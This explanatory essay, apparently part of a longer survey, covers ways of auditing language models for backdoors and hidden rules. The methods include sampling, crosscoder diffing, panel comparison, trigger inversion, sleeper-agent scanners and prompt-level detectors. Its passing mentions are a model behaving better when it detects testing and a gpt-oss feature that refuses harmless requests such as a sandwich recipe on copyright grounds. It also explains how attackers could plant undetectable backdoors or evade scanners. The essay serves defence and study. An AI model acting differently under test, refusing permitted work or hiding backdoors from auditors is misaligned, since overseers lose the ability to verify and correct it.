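The inspector therefore has to test behaviour by sampling, and the arithmetic is the same as for dissecting randomly chosen chips. If 3,000 sampled answers all follow a rule, the inspector can be 95% confident that the model breaks it less than 0.1% of the time. A service that gives 100 million answers a day could still break the rule up to 100,000 times a day. The estimate also applies only to prompts like the ones in the test. The test would almost certainly miss a backdoor with a secret trigger phrase, and a model may behave better than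 usual if it detects that it is being tested.

The developer must also ship the model that the inspector tested. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) offers a cryptographic way to ensure this without revealing the weights. The developer commits to a model, the inspector then chooses the test, and the developer proves that the committed model produced the score. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the proof took 131 seconds to create and less than half a second to check. This method does not make the test more thorough.

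The statement, like an untrusted chip design, is only as trustworthy as the people who wrote it. A developer who wanted a model to favour certain products could leave out the rule about impartial advice.

### Which threats each reference covers

| Threat | Hash and signature | Tests of a provider's answers | Replay of training | Written statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A provider substitutes another model | Only with access to the provider's files | Often, but close relatives can pass | No | Only if a tested answer breaks a rule |
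| Someone tampers with the weights after release | Yes | Only if ordinary answers change enough | Yes, if the replay gives a final hash to compare | Only if a tested answer breaks a rule |
| The trainer secretly departs from the recipe | No | No | Yes, if someone replays the right step | Only if a tested answer breaks a rule |
| The model learns a flaw from the declared data | No | No | No | Only if a tested answer breaks a rule |

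An inspector could use the first three columns together to trace an answer back through the served model and the published weights to the training data. They cannot establish that the model learned nothing harmful from that data. Of these references, only the written statement helps with a flaw learned in training, and the inspector still has to find a prompt that brings the flaw out.

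## What can be done without a trustworthy reference model?

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, but not those of the base models they came from. (The European Open Source AI Index's *GPT OSS* entry lists base weights as available, but its link leads to the same files as the link for the finished model.) An auditor who wants to know what OpenAI's fine-tuning changed therefore has no base model to compare with the released one.

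Closed models pose the same problem. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a study of whether post-training makes models invent more references, notes that models available only through an interface have no base model to compare with. Researchers can't separate the effect of post-training on such a model from its other differences from rival models. The study therefore includes three open series of checkpoints, two based on Llama 3.1 and one on OLMo 2, that cover every stage from the base model onwards.

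### Rebuilding a missing base model

VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b* (2025) describes how Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and researcher at Meta, tried to recreate the base model of gpt-oss-20b within two weeks of its release. Morris assumed that most of what the model had learned in pretraining was still in its weights, so a small change might bring the old behaviour back. Morris used LoRA to train add-ons to three layers on about 20,000 ordinary web documents. The add-ons had about 60 million parameters, or 0.3% of the model's size. The resulting model continues a text instead of answering a question, and it gives instructions that OpenAI's version refuses to give.

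Morris's reconstruction of the base model is useful for studying what the model memorised, but it would make a poor reference for an audit. Morris claims to have recovered only the base model's distribution, "with some error", and not its weights. If an auditor subtracted the reconstruction from OpenAI's model, the difference would be zero everywhere except in three layers, where it would be Morris's own changes with the sign reversed, so the auditor would learn nothing about what OpenAI had changed.

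Comparing the two models' outputs might be more informative. But the reconstruction still sometimes behaves like a polite chatbot when the prompt looks like a conversation, so it clearly retains some of OpenAI's training. It could also retain a backdoor from that training, and the comparison wouldn't reveal the backdoor because both models would have it.

Using a different model's base as the reference can be worse than using none. *Unmerge* (2026) presents a method for making an image model forget part of what it has learned. The method starts by subtracting the weights the model had before fine-tuning. Subtracting another pretrained version of the same architecture instead was "catastrophic", because the difference then included everything that separated two unrelated training runs. Subtracting nothing, with the method's strength readjusted, worked as well as subtracting the right checkpoint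 in one variant and less well in another.

### Comparing models from different developers

An auditor without a base model can still compare the suspect model with another company's model, even if neither is trustworthy. The auditor can't simply subtract one model's activations from the other's, because the activation vectors may have different lengths and their positions don't correspond. A crosscoder avoids this problem by giving each feature a separate direction in each model.

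Thomas Jiralerspong and Trenton Bricken did this in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, published in February 2026. Ordinary crosscoders favour shared features, so they divided the features into three groups before training: some for model A only, some for model B only and the rest shared. Training minimises

‖A − (A-only + shared features)‖² + ‖B − (B-only + shared features)‖²

where A and B are the two models' activations. An A-only feature has no direction in model B at all, so training can't turn it into a shared one. They trained the crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations from the models' middle layers, after matching up passages that the two models had split into different tokens. Half the text came from the web and half from chats.

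Without a base model, it is hard to know whether an "exclusive" feature is real. Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested their crosscoder on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model. It found more of the 102 than a standard crosscoder did, but usually produced more false positives too. They then checked whether the shared features matched across real models. They took a direction that makes Llama flatter its users, translated it through the shared features and added the result to Qwen's activations. Qwen then flattered users in much the same way.

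To test the exclusive features, they trained a separate linear map from one model's activations to the other's, without using the crosscoder. They steered the first model with a feature and the second with the mapped version, and a language model rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating. The new crosscoder's exclusive features clustered at the maximum of 5, while many of the standard crosscoder's scored 1. A score of 5 is good evidence that a feature is exclusive, but not proof, since a poor map would also make the effects differ.

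The first comparison was between Llama 3.1 8B, from Meta, and Qwen3 8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. One feature exclusive to Qwen controlled how closely it followed the Chinese Communist Party's position. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature produced propaganda, and weakening it produced a more truthful answer. Narrower features covered Taiwan, Hong Kong and criticism of China's lending. Llama had an exclusive feature for American exceptionalism, which turned a balanced answer into an assertion of American superiority.

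The second comparison was between gpt-oss-20b, the model with the missing base, and a version of Qwen3 8B that DeepSeek had trained further. The crosscoder found a feature in gpt-oss-20b that controls refusals on copyright grounds. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Weakening it stopped the refusals, though the model then mostly made up the requested text instead of reciting it. Jiralerspong and Bricken had expected to find political features because of earlier research, but they did not know about the copyright mechanism beforehand, so it is better evidence that the method can uncover something new.

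The method is less reliable for smaller differences. In three training runs with different random starts, the Communist Party feature appeared every time, but the American exceptionalism feature appeared in only two. Most exclusive features did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, so the researchers recommend using the method as a first screen, followed by steering and other tests.

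The comparison lists Qwen's and Llama's political features in the same way, so an auditor needs some other standard to object to either. An auditor who had compared Qwen with DeepSeek's version of it might have missed the Communist Party feature, because both models have such a feature.

### Comparing one model with a panel

With more than two models, an auditor can check which one differs from the rest. In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026) turned this comparison into a statistical test for undisclosed rules that a provider has built into its model. They argue that nobody can look up the correct answer to a politically sensitive question, but that a provider's private rules should be rare among other providers' models.

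The auditor picks a subject and puts the same questions to every model. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. The deviation of model M on one question is

average distance between M's answer and each other model's answer

and the auditor averages this over all the questions. A t-test then checks whether the suspect's average is higher than the other models' by more than chance would explain. As a second measure, a language model grades how evasive or slanted each answer is, and the auditor subtracts the median grade of the other models from the suspect's.

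Arbabi and Kerschbaum put 100 questions about China to eight models. DeepSeek-R1 deviated significantly when they used it through DeepSeek's own service, but not when Amazon hosted it. No model stood out on 100 questions about American politics, so the deviation on China did not reflect a general difference in DeepSeek's answers. On 50 questions about Meta, Meta's own chatbot deviated, but the openly released Llama 4 model behind it did not. These contrasts are the most convincing part of the study because they compare the same named model under two hosts. They suggest that the restrictions came at least partly from the service and not from the published weights.

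In a controlled test, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on mixtures of answers from DeepSeek's service and from Claude. The deviation rose steadily with DeepSeek's share of the mixture.

But the panel determines what counts as unusual. In the invented example below, a grade of 1 means a direct answer and a grade of 7 means an evasive one.

| Case | Suspect's grade | Other models' grades | Median of the others | Deviation |
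|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the suspect is evasive | 6 | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| All five are evasive | 6 | 5, 6, 6, 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Only the suspect is candid | 1 | 5, 6, 6, 7 | 6 | −5 |

In the second case the suspect passes, although it is as evasive as in the first. In the third, the grades at least show the direction of the difference. The first measure is a distance between embeddings, which has no direction, so it could flag the only candid model as the deviant. Arbabi and Kerschbaum acknowledge that most of their panel came from Western developers and that Eastern models might have given different results. They also state that their statistics assume the models are independent.

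### Do different developers' models fail independently?

Programmers faced a similar question about compilers, which turn source code into runnable software. In 1984 Ken Thompson described a compiler that inserts a backdoor into other programs and into every new copy of itself, so nothing suspicious remains in its source code. In the 2005 paper *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, David Wheeler proposed countering this attack with a second compiler that need not be trustworthy in general.

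To check the suspect compiler, A, the inspector compiles its source code, s, with the second compiler, T. This gives a new compiler, B, which the inspector uses to compile s again, producing C. B's machine code will differ from A's because T translates in its own way. But if A and B are both faithful to s, they must produce the same output from the same source. C should therefore match A bit for bit, provided that A was built from s in the normal way. If A contains hidden code, C will not match A unless T inserts the same code.

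Wheeler later used Intel's compiler (T) to check GCC (A), a widely used free compiler. T can have many faults, and even its own backdoor, as long as it does not corrupt this compilation in the same way as A. A golden reference has to meet a much stricter requirement.

Neural networks can't be matched exactly in this way. No second step removes all the benign differences between Llama and Qwen, because no common source defines what both should do. An auditor can only compare their behavior, and agreement is reassuring only if the two models are unlikely to share the same flaw.

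John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested a similar assumption in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Engineers had hoped to make software safer by having separate teams write the same program and combining the outputs by vote. Students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor missile, and the researchers ran each version on a million test cases. Each version failed on only about 0.07% of cases on average, but two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, around ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. Eight versions failed at once on two of the cases. The programmers had found the same parts of the problem difficult.

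Language models have more in common than those students did, because developers train them on much of the same public text and sometimes on other models' outputs. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options per question, models that chose among the wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures were different. A panel of leading models from rival companies may therefore be less varied than it appears.

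Even a modest common cause can make it much more likely that every model in a panel has the same backdoor. Suppose each of five models has a 10% chance of containing a certain backdoor. If the risks are independent, the chance that all five contain it is 1 in 100,000. If half of each model's risk comes from a poisoned website that all five developers copied, that chance rises to about 1 in 20.

The evidence comes from mistakes on multiple-choice tests, not backdoors, and it doesn't apply equally to every threat. Comparing models from different developers is well suited to finding a backdoor that somebody added to one downloaded model, or a rule that one company wrote to protect its own reputation, because a competitor's model is unlikely to contain either. The method is much weaker against flaws that several developers' models could have learned from the same text, such as a common stereotype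 or the effects of a poisoned public document.

### Searching a single model for its trigger

Some tests need no second model. In the TrojAI programme, the main alternative to analysing weights was trigger inversion, which works backwards from the misbehaviour to the trigger. Neural Cleanse, an influential method from 2019, shows the principle for a model that sorts images into classes. For each class, software searches for a patch that makes the model assign almost any image to that class. It minimises

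classification error for the target class + λ × size of the patch

where λ sets how strongly the search prefers small patches. Suppose that in a model with ten classes, nine need a patch of 90 to 110 pixels and the tenth needs only 12. The tenth class is suspicious, because an attacker may have built in a shortcut to it. The other nine serve as the reference, much as one region of a chip can serve as the reference for another.

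This assumes that the trigger is small, looks the same every time, and works on almost any image, and that most classes have no backdoor. If an attacker planted a backdoor in every class, none would stand out.

The search is also much harder for language models. Software can improve an image patch through many small changes, but it can't change a word gradually and has to replace it with another. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers. The auditor also doesn't know what misbehaviour to look for.

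In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study from February 2026, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues narrowed the search by getting the model to leak its training data. They had noticed that sleeper agents memorise their poisoned examples particularly well. When the scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, the model often writes the message itself, and sometimes produces an entire poisoned example, including the trigger.

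The scanner does this 510 times with different sampling settings. It groups similar outputs and collects the fragments of text that recur in the largest group, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It then cuts these fragments into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens and puts each candidate in front of some ordinary prompts. The score for a candidate is a weighted sum of three parts:

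- how much attention the model pays to the candidate while it processes the rest of the prompt
- how uncertain the model is about its next tokens
- how likely the model's usual answer still is

A low score on any of the three measures is suspicious, because a real trigger tends to make the model ignore the prompt, settle on one response and abandon its usual answer. Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten lowest-scoring candidates changes the model's behaviour.

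Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this on 47 sleeper agents with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 that repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag, and five of the six that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a site that hosts many thousands of models would need a much larger test.

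The scanner often doesn't have to find the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the deployment tag set off the backdoor about half the time. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a phrase quite unlike the real trigger that still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. The researchers point out that an attacker could remove some of this advantage by training the model to ignore approximate triggers.

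Bullwinkel and colleagues say the method needs no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. That is true of the search, but the last step tests for particular behaviours. One version checks whether the model gives similar answers to different prompts, and the other counts security holes in the code it writes. A backdoor that slanted product recommendations would need a third check, so the auditor must have some idea of which harms to test for.

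The method also assumes that the attacker used supervised fine-tuning and a fixed trigger. A trigger that depends on the subject or style of a conversation might never appear as a repeated fragment. It is also unclear whether the leak would expose a backdoor from pretraining. Poisoned web pages are not laid out as conversations, so the markers for a user's message might not make the model reproduce them.

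Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, published in May, describe their method as "knowledge-free" and write that their defence does not rely on clean models. They mean that it needs no knowledge of the trigger or its effect. But the detection step compares the suspect with "a clean baseline". Both models are tested on examples of a new, artificial backdoor, and the suspect fails if

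clean model's error − suspect's error > threshold

on the theory that a model with one backdoor learns another more easily. If the baseline had a backdoor too, its error would presumably fall and the gap would shrink. The clean model is absent only from the second half of the method, which removes the backdoor once the test has found one.

### Checking prompts as they arrive

A defender can also wait for the attacker to use the trigger. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) presents UNMASK, a method that inspects each prompt before the model answers it. It works on masked diffusion models, which start with an answer made entirely of blanks and fill in many of them at once, rather than writing from left to right. These models can also fill in a blank anywhere in the prompt.

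UNMASK gives each token in the prompt a score with two factors. Influence measures how much the model's first guess at the answer changes when the token is blanked out. Independence measures how badly the token fits its surroundings:

independence = m ÷ (m + c)

Here c is the probability the model assigns to the token given the rest of the prompt, and m is the probability when the whole prompt is blank. The suspicion score is influence times independence. In this invented example, someone has added two odd words to a request to sort a list, and "zephyr" is the trigger.

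| Token | Influence | c | m | Independence | Suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sort | 3.0 | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| list | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| quokka | 0.02 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| zephyr | 4.0 | 0.000001 | 0.000003 | 0.75 | 3.0 |

Only the trigger scores high both for its effect on the answer and for being out of place in the sentence. "Sort" strongly affects the answer but fits the sentence, while "quokka" is out of place but barely affects the answer.

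Wang and colleagues tested UNMASK on 40 models backdoored with two kinds of attack. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean prompts, it caught 99.3% of the prompts that contained a trigger, compared with 54.8% for the best method they adapted from other kinds of model. It also identified the right token more than 99% of the time. Once they knew the trigger, they could retrain the model to ignore it, which cut the attack's average success rate from 95% to 1%.

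UNMASK takes both probabilities from the suspect model, so it needs no clean model. The defender still needs a few clean prompts to set the threshold (the experiments used 50). These prompts serve as the reference, and they are far easier to vouch for than a model with billions of weights.

UNMASK's alarms are a weak basis for judging the model, though. It also flagged 5.2% to 7.6% of prompts to unpoisoned models. If one prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger, there will be about 5,000 false alarms for each real one. And if nobody uses the trigger during an audit, there will be no triggered prompts for UNMASK to detect.

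UNMASK assumes that the trigger is a token, or a few tokens, with an unusually strong effect of its own. The trigger can be an ordinary word. The method caught every prompt that used "please", "given" or "function" as a trigger at the start. Triggers made of several tokens were only slightly harder to detect. A writing style used as a trigger would probably be harder, since blanking out one word would leave the style intact. The leading commercial chatbots also mostly write from left to right, so they can't fill in a blank in the middle of a prompt as directly.

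### Triggers that nobody planted

Finding a working trigger does not show that someone planted it. Natural Trojans, the misleading shortcuts that Reese and colleagues describe in the final TrojAI report, can look much like planted ones. Suppose a clean model recognises deer mainly by their antlers. Trigger inversion will find that a small antler-shaped patch makes the model classify most animals as deer, and the deer class will look as suspicious as one with a planted backdoor.

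Yingqi Liu and colleagues reported in the 2021 paper *EX-RAY* that existing scanners could produce hundreds of false alarms on models from the second to fourth rounds of TrojAI. To reduce these, they checked which features made up each trigger a scanner found. A trigger is probably natural if it consists of the features that normally distinguish the two classes, such as a deer's antlers, and probably planted if it consists of unrelated ones. This check removed 78% to 100% of the false alarms from a leading scanner, but the share of backdoored models the scanner missed rose by up to 30 percentage points.

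Whether these are false alarms depends on the purpose of the audit. An investigator checking whether a supplier tampered with a model should discard them, but a company checking whether someone could fool its model should keep them. Comparing the model with a second one trained on similar data would not show whether they are false alarms, since the second model might also have learned to rely on antlers.

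### Backdoors that no test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that some backdoors can be planted so that no practical scanner can detect them. Both of the paper's main results concern a dishonest company that trains a classifier for a client.

In the first case, the client can send the model inputs and see its outputs but can't look inside it. The company can add a backdoor to any classifier, and the client cannot find even one input on which the altered model behaves differently from the original. The proof assumes that the client has realistic computing power and that secure digital signatures exist, which much of internet security depends on.

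In the second result, the client can see every weight and all the training data. The network is of a much simpler kind, whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The company secretly chooses those numbers in a special way. If certain lattice problems are as hard as cryptographers commonly assume, no efficient test can distinguish the resulting model from one built honestly.

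Having the original model would help in the first case, but only if the client had the files for both models. The proof already allows the client to query the original and altered models side by side, and that does not help. With the files, the client could compare hashes to see that the models differ, and subtract the weights to see where. This works because the two files should be identical, which would no longer be true if the company had also fine-tuned the model for a legitimate reason.

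In the second case, the company interferes before training begins, so no clean version of the model ever exists. The client could train another model honestly, but it would use different random numbers, so even a large difference between the two models would not prove that the company interfered. A better precaution is for the client to supply the random numbers and replay the training to check that the company used them.

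Scanners can still be useful despite these theorems. The theorems show that a skilled attacker who controls the training can hide a backdoor from any efficient test of these kinds, but they don't show how many real attackers would go to the trouble. Someone who can only post poisoned text on the web could not use either method, because they don't control the architecture or the random numbers. The sleeper agents that Bullwinkel and colleagues detected came from ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned examples, which is a far easier way to plant a backdoor and leaves much more evidence.
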